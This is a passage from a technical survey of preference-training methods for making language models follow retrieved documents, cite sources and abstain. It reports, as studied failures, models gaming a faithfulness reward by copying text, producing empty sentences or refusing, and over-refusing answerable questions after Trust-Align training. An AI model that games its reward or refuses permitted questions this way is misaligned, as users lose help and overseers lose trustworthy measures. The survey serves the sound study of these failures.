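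They also computed a direction in the model's internal activity before DPO training, defined as the average activity when the model follows the passage minus the average when it follows memory. Adding this direction to the starting model raised the share of passage answers from 46.7% to 56.9%, about 35% of DPO's gain on the same questions, with little effect on general tests. Subtracting it from the DPO model cut the share to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of the same size.

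The starting model could apparently already pick out the passage's answer, and DPO mostly made it more likely to give that answer. This would explain why SSFO needs so few pairs, and why the audit's DPO run made most of its progress on ConFiQA in the first fifth of training. The evidence is not conclusive, because subtracting the direction also made the model less likely to give a clear answer of either kind, and DPO may have changed parts of the model that the audit did not measure.

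A model that follows its context more often does not necessarily interpret it more accurately. After DPO, the HotpotQA score stayed the same for the 1.5B model, fell from 0.566 to 0.536 for the 3B model, and fell by 0.095 for Llama-3.2-3B. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports a similar problem with other methods. The method that most reduced errors from relying on memory cut them by 8.6% on average but increased misreadings of the context by as much as 12.8%.

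### When the passage is wrong

Every ConFiQA training pair rewards the model for repeating something false. The prompt contains only the passage and the question, and doesn't instruct the model to answer from the passage. A model can therefore do well by accepting whatever it reads.

In one example, the passage names Hikaru Nakamura as the author of *The Silmarillion*. Before training, Llama 3 8B answered that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote it, not Nakamura, but after training it named only Nakamura. In another example, the automatic replacement garbled a passage about Charles Perrault, the author of "Cinderella", and the trained Qwen2 7B answered that he was known for his contributions to international crime.

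The trained models are right if the user wants to know what the passage says, but Llama's original answer is much better if the user wants to know who wrote the book, because it gives the true author and points out the error. When the request is unclear, the best reply might be "The passage names Nakamura, but the author was Tolkien." This reply would fail on ConFiQA's measure, which rejects any response that mentions the true answer. Some of the measured gain may come from models that no longer warn the reader about the error.

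*When Context Misleads* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust answers as a model writes them, scores answers to misleading passages against the facts when the user wants the truth, and against the passage when the user asks the model to follow it strictly. Context-DPO trains only for the second kind of request but applies the result to both.

Training a model to resist false context can cause the opposite problem. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of each of 1,000 questions, with no context, misleading context, correct context and irrelevant context. Misleading context, such as an answer key with the wrong answer, lowered the accuracy of every model they tested. GPT-5.5 fell from 96.0% to 86.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 96.0% to 84.7%.

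They then trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO to prefer the correct answer over the one the misleading context suggested:

| Training | Misleading context | Correct context | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.5% |
| DPO on misleading context only | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.9% |
| DPO on all four versions | 63.1% | 80.0% | 72.0% |

Training only on misleading context made the model more resistant to false hints but much worse at using correct ones. With the same training, Qwen3-4B's score with correct context fell by only 2.7 points, so the size of the loss depends on the model. Training equally on all four versions avoided the loss on both models.

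This remedy suits problems that a model can solve without the context. The chosen answer is correct in all four versions, so the model can learn to check a hint against its own reasoning. But a model has no independent way to check the facts in a company's manual or a patient's notes, so it needs some evidence about whether the source is reliable.

### One weight for two kinds of source

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, tested whether preference training can teach a model to take a source's reliability into account. The model first sees clues that favour one of two answers, then encounters either social pressure or testimony in favour of the other. It should keep its answer under social pressure alone, but switch if the testimony comes from a reliable source. If the source is right only half the time, the model should keep its answer, because the testimony provides no evidence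 for either one.

Ordinary preference training of this kind has two sets of pairs, one that rewards resisting pressure and one that rewards accepting testimony. Yang and Yeung changed the weight on the second set and trained Qwen2.5-7B at each setting:

| Weight on accepting testimony | Switches for a reliable source | Keeps its answer against a worthless source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
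| 1 | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |
| No training | 67% | 52% |

No weight produced good results with both reliable and worthless evidence. At one end of the range, the model ignored reliable evidence, and at the other it accepted worthless evidence. Before this training, the model did better than the trade-off would suggest, so the training removed some of its ability to tell the sources apart.

This happens because the labels depend on whether the model faces bare pressure or testimony, not on whether the testimony is reliable. Changing the weight therefore makes the model more or less willing to accept testimony in general. Similarly, Context-DPO's pairs always favour the passage and contain no information about whether it deserves to be followed.

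### Labelling the source's reliability

Yang and Yeung's remedy is to state the source's reliability in the training examples and let it determine the chosen answer. Let $p$ be the probability of the model's first answer, given the clues, and let $r$ be the probability that the source is right. After the source argues for the other answer, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the first answer as

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

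These odds fall below 1 exactly when $r$ is greater than $p$, so the model should switch only when the source is more reliable than its first answer. For example, a source with a reliability of 0.75 should change an answer held at 0.70, where the odds become 2.33 × 0.33 = 0.78, but not one held at 0.80, where they become 4 × 0.33 = 1.33. The model cannot learn a fixed response to each reliability figure, because the right response also depends on $p$.

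After DPO on these examples, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64% before training. It always switched for the clearly reliable sources and always kept its answer against the worthless ones. IPO, another preference method, did about as well (86%), while SFT on the same chosen answers scored only 50%. But Sun and colleagues found that SFT on their four versions nearly matched DPO on Qwen3-4B, so the contrast between chosen and rejected answers may matter more for some tasks than for others.

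The trained model was still somewhat too slow to switch. It also handled percentages better than counts, even though the training had used only decimals. Its accuracy was 81% when the source was described as "correct 75% of the time" but 43% with wording such as "3 of 4 comparable cases".

A larger weakness is that the model relies on what a source claims about its own reliability. When an independent audit gave one reliability figure and the source claimed another, the trained model followed the audit in only 25% of cases, down from 46% before training. An unreliable source could exploit this by exaggerating its record. Yang and Yeung suggest adding examples in which the audit and the claim conflict. Most real documents give no reliability figure, and the method remains untested on them.

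## Trust-Align: training for supported citations and refusals

The passages in Context-DPO's training pairs always contain an answer. Real searches often return pages that don't, and a model that relies on its documents should then decline instead of answering from memory. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs that teach a model to cite supporting documents and to refuse when the documents contain no answer. Their method, Trust-Align, beat earlier methods in 26 of 27 comparisons on their own measure, Trust-Score. Most of that gain appears after SFT on the chosen answers, and the trained models can refuse far too often on new kinds of question.

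### One unanswerable question

Song and colleagues give the example of a question about how many state parks Virginia has. The reference answer is 38. The retrieved passage mentions 30 National Park Service units and 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail, but gives no number of state parks. A model could respond in at least three ways:

| Response | Does the passage support it? | Right decision? |
|---|---|---|
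| Virginia has 38 state parks, citing the passage | No | No |
| Virginia has 30 National Park Service units, citing the passage | Yes | No |
| The documents do not give the number of state parks | No citation to check | Yes |

The first response would score poorly on citation recall and precision, even though it is true. The second would score perfectly on both without answering the question. A refusal contains no cited statements, so a citation audit has to exclude it, and a model can then raise its average by answering only when citing is easy.

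For example, Llama 3 8B answered only 14 of the 948 test questions in ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, when it was given two worked examples and told to refuse if the documents were insufficient. Its citation score on those 14 was 86.5 out of 100, higher than GPT-4's 84.4, although GPT-4 answered 87% of the questions.

The example also shows why it is hard to label questions as answerable. A search for "38" would find a match in the passage, even though the passage doesn't support the answer. Song and colleagues therefore follow the word search with TRUE, an NLI classifier, which correctly rejects the match. They count a question as answerable if the documents entail at least one of the expected claims, so a partial answer is enough.

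### The parts of Trust-Score

Trust-Score averages three scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{Trust-Score} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\text{F1}_{\text{refusal}} + \text{F1}_{\text{answer}} + \text{F1}_{\text{citation}}\right)$$

The refusal score is the average of two F1 scores, one for refusing unanswerable questions and one for answering answerable ones. ASQA has 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable questions, so a model that answers everything scores 39.2 and one that refuses everything scores 26.3. On ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, the documents answer only 207 of 1,000 questions, so refusing everything scores 44.2. A refusal score therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the questions is answerable.

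The answer score ignores expected claims that the documents do not contain. Let $G$ be the expected claims, $D$ the claims in the documents and $R$ the claims in the response. For one question,

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{|G \cap D \cap R|}{|G \cap D|}.$$

Suppose an ideal answer has four claims, and the documents contain two of them. A model gives one of those two and adds the two missing from the documents from memory. Ordinary recall would be 3/4, which rewards the model for ignoring the documents, while this measure counts only claims found in the documents and gives 1/2. Song and colleagues add up these scores across questions, then divide the total by the number of questions the model answered and, separately, by the number it could have answered. The answer score is the harmonic mean of the two results.

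The citation score combines recall and precision over answered questions only. Its precision rule is more lenient than the one in the 2023 search-engine audit. As published, the formula penalizes a citation only if that citation fails to support the statement and the remaining citations support the statement on their own. An invented claim whose only citation is irrelevant therefore lowers recall but not precision.

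### Building the pairs

Song and colleagues began with about 10,000 questions from the training sets of ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, whose questions have long lists of answers. They favoured questions that a model rated as hard to answer without documents. For each, they retrieved 100 documents, picked five that together covered the expected answers as fully as all 100 did, and recombined these into sets containing different amounts of the evidence. To make unanswerable versions, they chose documents that resembled the supporting ones but entailed none of the expected claims. This produced about 70,000 combinations of question and documents.

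For an answerable question, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer by joining the expected claims into prose and labelling each one. A program then replaced the labels with citations to a small set of documents that covered the claims. For an unanswerable question, the chosen answer was a standard refusal.

The rejected answers came from Llama 2 7B after SFT on the same datasets. It made at least one of five kinds of error in 40,985 of its responses. The examples below imagine the same errors in answers about the library notice:

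| Error | Example | Responses with this error |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answer | Asked for the reopening and due dates, it gives only the first | 14,783 |
| Answering when it should refuse | Asked about fines, it says there are none | 13,067 |
| Too many citations | It cites the notice and an irrelevant news story for the due date | 12,656 |
| Improper citation | It cites only the news story for the due date | 9,592 |
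| Refusing when it should answer | It says that the notice gives no due date | 8,786 |

The team scored how serious each response's errors were and kept the worst half. A wrong decision to answer or refuse scores 0.50. If the model rightly attempts an answer, the severity is

$$0.40\,(1-\text{F1}_{\text{answer}}) + 0.34\,(1-\text{citation precision}) + 0.26\,(1-\text{citation recall}).$$

An attempt that scores 0.5 on all three measures therefore has a severity of 0.50, the same as an unnecessary refusal. This selection left about 19,000 pairs for DPO.

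A model can't do well on these pairs by always refusing, because the rejected answers include unnecessary refusals. In the legal pairs that Franzone and colleagues rewrote, by contrast, a refusal was nearly always the better answer.

### Results by model and dataset

Each cell in the next table lists Trust-Scores for FRONT, SFT and DPO, in that order. FRONT is an earlier method that trains models to ground their citations but not to refuse. SFT trains only on Trust-Align's chosen answers, while DPO trains on both the chosen and rejected answers.

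| Model | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.2 / 65.4 / 67.5 | 21.4 / 50.4 / 51.0 | 30.5 / 41.5 / 44.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3 / 60.9 / 58.9 | 15.8 / 44.7 / 48.2 | 22.4 / 38.6 / 40.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.7 / 63.4 / 70.1 | 21.7 / 45.5 / 48.5 | 31.4 / 44.0 / 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.7 / 66.5 / 69.2 | 18.9 / 51.0 / 55.0 | 27.2 / 44.8 / 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42.6 / 51.4 / 54.8 | 16.9 / 35.1 / 35.8 | 19.7 / 29.1 / 32.4 |
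| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.6 / 58.0 / 60.6 | 17.4 / 43.7 / 47.8 | 24.9 / 32.4 / 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.0 / 60.3 / 65.9 | 31.7 / 44.8 / 50.6 | 27.2 / 37.4 / 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0 / 65.8 / 68.3 | 28.1 / 50.9 / 51.4 | 46.3 / 44.0 / 45.0 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 58.2 / 66.3 / 67.3 | 18.8 / 52.8 / 54.6 | 34.7 / 45.0 / 46.1 |

DPO beat FRONT everywhere except with Qwen2.5 7B on ELI5, and beat SFT everywhere except with Llama 3.2 1B on ASQA. Averaged over the 27 combinations, SFT scored 14.5 points above FRONT, and DPO added another 2.6. Most of the improvement seems to come from good examples that include refusals, and a smaller part from the contrast with rejected answers.

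DPO's gains over SFT came mainly from citations, where it scored higher in 25 of 27 cases. Its effect on refusals was mixed. For Llama 3 8B on ASQA, DPO raised the citation score from 81.0 to 88.3 and cut the share of questions answered from 69.0% to 56.4%. Song and colleagues regard fewer answers as a good sign, because the model attempts fewer questions it can't answer from the documents. But the refusal score fell slightly, from 66.1 to 65.5, so refusing more often did not make its refusals more accurate. The published figures imply that after DPO the model still answered 119 of the 338 unanswerable questions and refused 194 of the 610 answerable ones.

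Leaving unanswerable questions out of the training pairs had a much larger effect. These are the ASQA results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training questions | Questions answered | Refusal | Answer | Citation | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable only | 100% | 39.2 | 56.5 | 81.4 | 59.0 |
| Both kinds | 56.4% | 65.5 | 53.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 |

When trained without examples of refusal, the model never refused. Its citations were also worse, probably in part because it tried to cite documents for answers they did not contain. Instructing a model to refuse when necessary did not replace training. The original Llama 2 7B answered 94.3% of the ASQA questions with an ordinary prompt, but none with that instruction.

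TRUE both helped build the training data and scored the citations in the tests, so some of the gain could reflect habits that suit this classifier, just as SummaC's double role might have inflated the RESET results. Song and colleagues rebuilt the ASQA and QAMPARI tests without using TRUE to decide which questions were answerable and found similar trends, but TRUE apparently still judged the citations.

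Trust-Score can also overrate models that refuse too often. On ExpertQA, which was not in the training data, the published scores imply that the documents answered about 31% of the questions. After Trust-Align, Llama 3.2 3B answered only 7.2%, so it refused at least three quarters of the questions it could have answered. Its Trust-Score still rose from 41.0 to 49.0. The citation score rose from 38.4 to 78.4 because it is calculated only on answered questions, and this gain outweighed the fall in the answer score from 33.5 to 11.7. Model comparisons that use Trust-Score should therefore also include its three component scores and the share of questions answered.

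### APO: errors in a single statement

Trust-Align labels a whole answer as chosen or rejected, even if only one sentence is wrong. An earlier paper, *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), applied preferences to individual statements. Its method, APO (automatic preference optimization), starts with SFT on 6,330 examples of cited answers. It then generates 95,263 preference pairs, each containing two versions of the next statement in an answer.

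A critic model first checks whether the documents cited for a statement are relevant and support it. The generator writes the chosen version from suitable documents. It writes the rejected version either from irrelevant documents or under an instruction to invent a fact, mix up facts from several documents, or leave out a key point. One kind of rejected statement is fully supported by its source but does not help answer the question, like the sentence about National Park Service units.

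Suppose an answer about the library has already given the reopening date. The chosen next statement might be that old loans are due on 31 May, and the rejected one that they are due on 3 May, which mixes up two facts in the notice. APO applies the DPO loss to each such pair and averages over the statements in the answer. The training signal therefore applies to the sentence with the error, whereas an ordinary pair would spread it over the whole text. APO also returns to the SFT examples at fixed intervals, which should keep the model from overfitting to artificial mistakes.

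On ASQA, ELI5 and StrategyQA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, Li and colleagues report the best citation F1 of the methods they compared, along with better answers. The critic is a 7-billion-parameter model, so its mistakes end up in the labels. The chosen side of every pair is a statement, so the pairs do not directly teach a model when to give no answer.

### PA-RAG: one goal at a time

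*PA-RAG* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model with SFT on about 59,000 cited answers that ChatGPT wrote and a program corrected. It then uses three separate rounds of DPO, one each for completeness, resistance to distracting documents and citation quality.

In the first round, the generator writes the rejected answers without some of the useful documents, which leaves the answers incomplete. The training prompt includes those documents, so training penalizes the model for overlooking them. The second round adds four documents that do not contain the answer. The chosen answer is written without these four, and the rejected answer is an incomplete one written with them. In the third round, the chosen and rejected answers have the same text and differ only in the citation that follows it, so style and length cannot affect the label.

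The table shows Llama 2 7B's results on ASQA at each stage. Correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response. MAUVE measures fluency by comparing the distribution of the model's text with that of human text.

| After this stage | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 80.1 |
| SFT | 38.0 | 75.7 | 70.2 | 85.0 |
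| DPO for completeness | 44.0 | 77.7 | 68.3 | 83.9 |
| DPO for resisting distraction | 46.4 | 75.3 | 71.6 | 84.8 |
| DPO for citations | 46.2 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 85.4 |

SFT produced most of the improvement in citations, and DPO produced most of the improvement in correctness. The final model was as fluent as the one after SFT. Two other Llama models also showed no consistent loss of fluency, although MAUVE does not measure whether readers would like the answers. These results are fairly direct evidence that preference training can improve support without making the prose worse. TRUE was again used both to provide the training signal for citations and to evaluate them.

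The order of the rounds matters. When Wu and colleagues trained for resistance to distraction first, correctness fell from 38.0 to 25.9 on ASQA and from 68.5 to 37.5 on TriviaQA, which was not in the training data. They think the model learned to ignore documents in general because it had not yet learned to use the good ones. Mixing the first two sets of pairs in one round also did badly, scoring 33.7 on ASQA. SFT on the chosen answers from both rounds, in the better order, gave a correctness of only 32.2, compared with 46.4 after DPO.

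PA-RAG's training documents always include the answer, even in the round with distractions. It therefore trains a model to find and cite evidence, but not to recognize when the evidence is missing.

### GRACE: a reward with gates

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reinforcement learning reward that combines the decision to answer with the quality of the answer. The model must either quote its evidence and answer, or state that the evidence is insufficient. If it states that the evidence is insufficient, it may still offer a clearly marked guess from memory, which receives no reward.

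The reward has three components, and the model can earn each one only after passing the previous check:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong decision to answer or abstain | 0.5 |
| Right format, correctly abstains | 1.5 |
| Right format, correctly answers | 1.5 + $C$ |

Here $C$ is a weighted sum of two ROUGE-L scores, which measure how closely the wording matches a reference. One compares the quoted evidence with the correct passage, and the other compares the answer with the reference answer. A well-written but made-up answer earns only 0.5, because the model cannot earn the content score after making the wrong decision.

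The formula still leans slightly towards answering. Let $p$ be the model's chance that the documents are sufficient. In the right format, answering earns an average of $0.5 + p(1 + C)$ and abstaining earns $1.5 - p$. Answering pays more when

$$p > \frac{1}{2 + C}.$$

With an expected content score of 0.5, the model should answer whenever the chance that the question is answerable exceeds 40%. A developer who considers fabricated answers worse than unnecessary refusals could raise the reward for correct refusals.

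To build the training data, Zhao and colleagues retrieve documents with several search methods, then make sure that half of the document sets contain the evidence and remove it from the other half. They train with a variant of GRPO and argue that a continuous reward avoids groups of identical scores, which left the GRPO runs in the earlier audit with little training signal. That is true for answerable questions, but an unanswerable question has only three possible rewards, so a group in which every response abstains still gives no signal.

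An LLM judge scored the results on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, and HotpotQA. The figures are percentages of correct responses, before and after training:

| Model | QASPER, answerable | QASPER, unanswerable | HotpotQA, answerable | HotpotQA, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.8 → 74.3 | 42.2 → 74.9 | 89.5 → 91.6 | 60.8 → 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6 → 70.1 | 30.7 → 74.5 | 27.4 → 88.9 | 89.2 → 44.6 |

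GRACE lowered Qwen3-4B's score on answerable QASPER questions by 4.6 points and raised its score on unanswerable ones by 32.7. On HotpotQA, Llama shifted in the opposite direction, from refusing too often before training to answering more than half of the questions it should have declined. Each result comes from a single training run.

Zhao and colleagues also tested released Trust-Align models. On QASPER, the 8B version handled 97.6% of unanswerable questions correctly but only 9.7% of answerable ones. The researchers were promoting a rival method trained on questions from the same two datasets, and their prompt added three worked examples that Trust-Align had not been trained with. Still, the result is consistent with the excessive refusals on ExpertQA. A model that learns when to refuse one kind of question may apply the wrong threshold to another.

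### F-DPO: repairing existing pairs

Building thousands of new pairs is expensive, and many developers already have large preference datasets. F-DPO, the method that Chaduvula and colleagues used to reduce hallucinations, corrects the labels instead. Each answer has a factuality label $h$, which is 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it does not. The method swaps a pair when the chosen answer is the only one with a hallucination:

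$$(y_w, y_l) \leftarrow (y_l, y_w) \quad \text{if } h_w = 1 \text{ and } h_l = 0$$

The labels $h_w$ and $h_l$ move with their answers. F-DPO then requires a wider gap between the two answers when they differ in factuality. With $s_\theta$ as in DPO and a positive margin $\gamma$, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \gamma\,(h_l - h_w)\big).$$

Suppose a rater preferred a friendly message that gives the library's due date as 13 May over a curt one that correctly says 31 May. Here $h_w = 1$ and $h_l = 0$, so the method swaps the two messages and the curt one becomes the chosen answer. The difference $h_l - h_w$ is now 1. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the two scores start equal, the loss is $-\log \sigma(-1) = 1.31$, compared with 0.69 in ordinary DPO. The push towards the correct answer is proportional to $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ instead of 0.50, which makes it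 about 46% stronger. The margin also keeps this push stronger than in ordinary DPO after the model has begun to prefer the correct answer.

F-DPO's labels record whether an answer is factual rather than whether the supplied documents support it, so the method can miss unsupported claims. If the library really has waived its fines, both answers in the original library pair are factual, so F-DPO neither swaps the pair nor adds a margin, and training still favours the unsupported promise. The labels could also penalize faithful summaries of false documents, as the truthfulness ratings behind Tulu 3's pairs may have done. For grounded answers, $h$ would have to record whether the documents support the text.

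### When the documents are missing

Training on retrieval-backed answers can also do harm if the prompt leaves out the documents. *FLAME* (2024) tested preference pairs in which the chosen answer drew on retrieved documents and the rejected answer came from the model's own memory. Training on these pairs made the model hallucinate more when it answered without documents, even though the chosen answers were more factual.

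A likely reason is that the chosen answers contain details the model never learned. Without the source in the prompt, the model can't learn to look those details up, but it can learn that answers with specific names and dates are preferred, so it invents them. SSFO, by contrast, keeps the passage in the prompt, so the model can learn to rely on it. A system whose searches sometimes return nothing needs a separate test for those requests, since a model that cites well with documents may still invent answers without them.

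## Exam explanations and long answers: what happens when support is the reward

Trust-Align and GRACE reward both support and a separate decision about whether to answer. A simpler approach is to train the model to raise a classifier's score for how well the text is supported. RLearner-LLM used this approach on exam explanations, but its entailment score did not improve reliably. *Copying Is Not Grounding*, an October 2026 study, used the share of supported sentences as the reward, and the models learned to copy their sources, state the obvious or refuse to answer.

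### Scoring an explanation by the answer it implies

Bao and colleagues train models to explain the correct answers to multiple-choice exam questions in biology, medicine and law. Their entailment score measures whether the explanation implies the correct option. Unlike the entailment checks on citations, it doesn't check the explanation against a document, so an explanation can get full marks with an invented reason that leads to the right answer. A model can most easily satisfy the score by stating the answer in its explanation.

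To discourage this, the team added a second score from a verifier, a small language model trained to rate explanations from 1 to 5. They combined the two scores in two ways. With $S$ as the entailment score and $V$ as the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$H_A = 0.5\,S + 0.5\,V, \qquad H_M = 0.7\,S \times 0.3\,V - 0.002 \times \frac{\text{words}}{100}.$$

$H_M$ also drops to zero if the explanation mentions too little of the correct option. $H_M$ multiplies the two scores, so the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 only scale the product by 0.21 and favour neither score.

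Suppose the question is which gas plants take in for photosynthesis. One explanation reads, "Carbon dioxide. The answer is carbon dioxide." The other says that plants build sugars from carbon, which they get from the air as carbon dioxide, and that oxygen is a by-product. With invented scores:

| | Repeats the answer | Gives a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment score | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Verifier's rating | 2 out of 5 (0.25) | 4 out of 5 (0.75) |
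| $H_A$ | 0.615 | 0.775 |
| $H_M$ | 0.051 | 0.125 |

Entailment alone would make the repetition the chosen answer, but the reasoned explanation scores higher under both combined rewards. The two combined rewards differ more on a polished explanation that never reaches the answer. With a top rating and an entailment score of zero, it earns 0.5 under $H_A$ and nothing under $H_M$.

The team sampled three explanations for each of 500 questions, kept pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.05, and trained with DPO. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on questions from a biology course at Cardiff:

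| Training | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 0.196 |
| DPO on the verifier's rating alone | 0.137 |
| DPO on entailment alone | 0.142 |
| DPO on $H_A$, two training sets | 0.139 and 0.141 |
| DPO on $H_M$, two training sets | 0.182 and 0.186 |

The headline result of 0.182 beat either signal alone but fell short of SFT. Bao and colleagues write that both combined rewards beat the single signals, but their figures for $H_A$ are no better than those for entailment alone. The gain could therefore come from multiplying the scores, the length penalty or the rule about mentioning the answer. They also warn that this kind of training produces repetitive snippets that score well on the classifier, but on this test DPO on entailment oddly lowered the entailment score.

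### What 100 questions can show

Each of these averages covers 100 questions. If most explanations score close to 0 or 1, an average of 0.19 has a margin of error of about 0.08, which is more than the whole range in the table. The test therefore cannot rank the five kinds of training. But when the team repeated the work on two biology courses with a stricter selection of questions, Qwen3-8B again scored lower than after SFT on both. The lack of improvement is probably real, even if the size of the loss is uncertain.

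Across three models and five courses, the combined reward raised the entailment score in 11 of 15 cases. If the cases were independent coin tosses, 11 or more gains would occur about 6% of the time, but the cases share models and questions. Some gains are too large to be noise. On Cardiff Biology, LLaMA-2-13B's score rose from 0.056 after SFT to 0.321 with the combined reward. But DPO on the verifier's rating alone raised it to between 0.291 and 0.297, so about nine tenths of that gain did not require including the entailment score in the reward.

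The SFT version of LLaMA-2-13B was also a weak starting point. Between 44% and 80% of its explanations, depending on the course, repeated a six-word sequence, and many contained web links that the team counted as invented. Even so, GPT-4o-mini chose its explanations over those of the model trained on the verifier's rating in 69% of 100 comparisons, so the true rate is probably between 60% and 78%. This is good evidence that the judge rated the wordier model higher, though the comparison didn't include the combined reward.

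The same judge preferred Qwen3-8B trained with the combined reward to its SFT version in 95% of comparisons, but it also preferred GPT-4o-mini's own explanations to those of the reward-trained Qwen3-8B in 95%. Bao and colleagues treat the first result as a success and attribute the second to a bias towards length. The second might also mean that GPT-4o-mini explained the answers better, or that it favoured its own writing. The entailment results have a similar weakness, because the same classifier selected the training pairs and scored the tests.

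### Why copying raises a faithfulness reward

A reward based on documents is equally easy to satisfy. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied a common faithfulness reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model finds supported by the supplied passages. They separated copied sentences from authored ones, which the model writes in its own words. A sentence counts as copied if at least half its words fall inside runs of five or more words taken from the passages.

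Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, $s_a$ the share of authored sentences it accepts, and $\rho$ the share of the answer that is copied. The reward is then

$$R = \rho\, s_c + (1-\rho)\, s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of copied sentences and 80% of those the model writes itself. If copying rises from 20% to 60% of the answer, the reward rises from 0.83 to 0.89, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

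The gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ is large in practice. In answers from four untrained models, authored sentences were unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. People who marked errors in models' answers for the RAGTruth dataset found them in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the checker alone doesn't explain the gap.

Part of the gap is deserved because a copied sentence is supported, but that support comes from whoever wrote the source. Copying also helps the reader less when the passage does not quite fit the question, as with the passages about biological evolution that Bing Chat copied in the 2023 audit.

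### Penalties that lead to other shortcuts

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested it on ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions. All figures except the word counts are percentages. "Empty" is the share of supported authored sentences that the checker would accept from the question alone. The last column is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

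| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a divergence penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with both penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

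With plain GRPO, the model earned an almost perfect reward by giving very short answers made mostly of copied text. Llama-3.1-8B instead often answered with sentences such as "A film was made" or "A song was released", which earned a reward of 99.8% but contained only 0.5% of the expected answers.

The divergence penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original, kept copying at its old level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and the model became more likely to refuse. The penalty does not depend on why an answer earns a high reward, so increasing it reduces good and bad changes alike. If the original model gives a copied answer and a well-grounded one equally often, and both earn the same reward, the solution given earlier for the best model keeps them equally likely at every value of $\beta$.

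The copy penalty lowers the reward for copied text just enough that a copied sentence no longer has an advantage over one the model writes itself. Copying fell, but the model then refused 64.5% of the questions. A refusal such as "The passages do not contain the answer" copies nothing, and the checker evidently accepts most refusals, since the average reward stayed at 92.0%. Across all the tests, 47.2% of this method's refusals were to questions that the passages answered at least in part.

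DPO also increased copying, even though its training pairs ranked answers only by support. When the team paired answers that copied equally, copying still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%. The five-word rule may miss part of the cause, because rewarding support favours close paraphrase as well as copying. Among authored sentences, the checker accepted 91% of those closest in wording to the passages and 75% of those furthest away.

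### Credit for authored sentences

GRPO has a further problem with long answers, because it gives every sentence the advantage of the whole answer. In the untrained models' answers, it would make 72.0% of copied sentences and 75.5% of well-grounded authored sentences more likely, counting only sentences whose probability it would change. A fabricated sentence can also become more likely if the rest of the answer is good.

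Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), the remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, or if the checker accepts it with the question in place of the passages. For the remaining sentences, let $p$ be the checker's estimated probability that the passages support the sentence. The credit is

$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right).$$

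The credit is zero up to a probability of 0.5 and rises to 1 when the checker is certain. Suppose a user writes, "The library has reopened. What should borrowers know?" and the model answers from the notice in five sentences:

| Sentence | Copied? | Question alone supports it? | Checker's probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library reopened on 3 May after roof repairs. | Yes | – | – | 0 |
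| The library is open again. | No | Yes | – | 0 |
| You can visit between 10 and 6 from Tuesday to Saturday. | No | No | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Anything you borrowed before the closure has to be back by 31 May. | No | No | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Late returns carry no fine. | No | No | 0.05 | 0 |

The ordinary reward for this answer is 0.80 because the notice supports four of the five sentences. If the other sampled answers scored lower on average, GRPO would make all five sentences more likely, including the invented promise about fines.

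ASC instead compares each sentence's credit with the credits of all the sentences sampled for that question, normally from eight answers. If these five were the only ones, the average credit would be 0.32 and the standard deviation 0.40. The two sentences that earned credit would have advantages of about 1.5 and 0.9, and the other three about −0.8. There is nothing wrong with the copied first sentence, since the opening date is useful to a borrower. ASC treats it like a fabrication because copying doesn't show that the model can report a fact in its own words.

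### Results on four models

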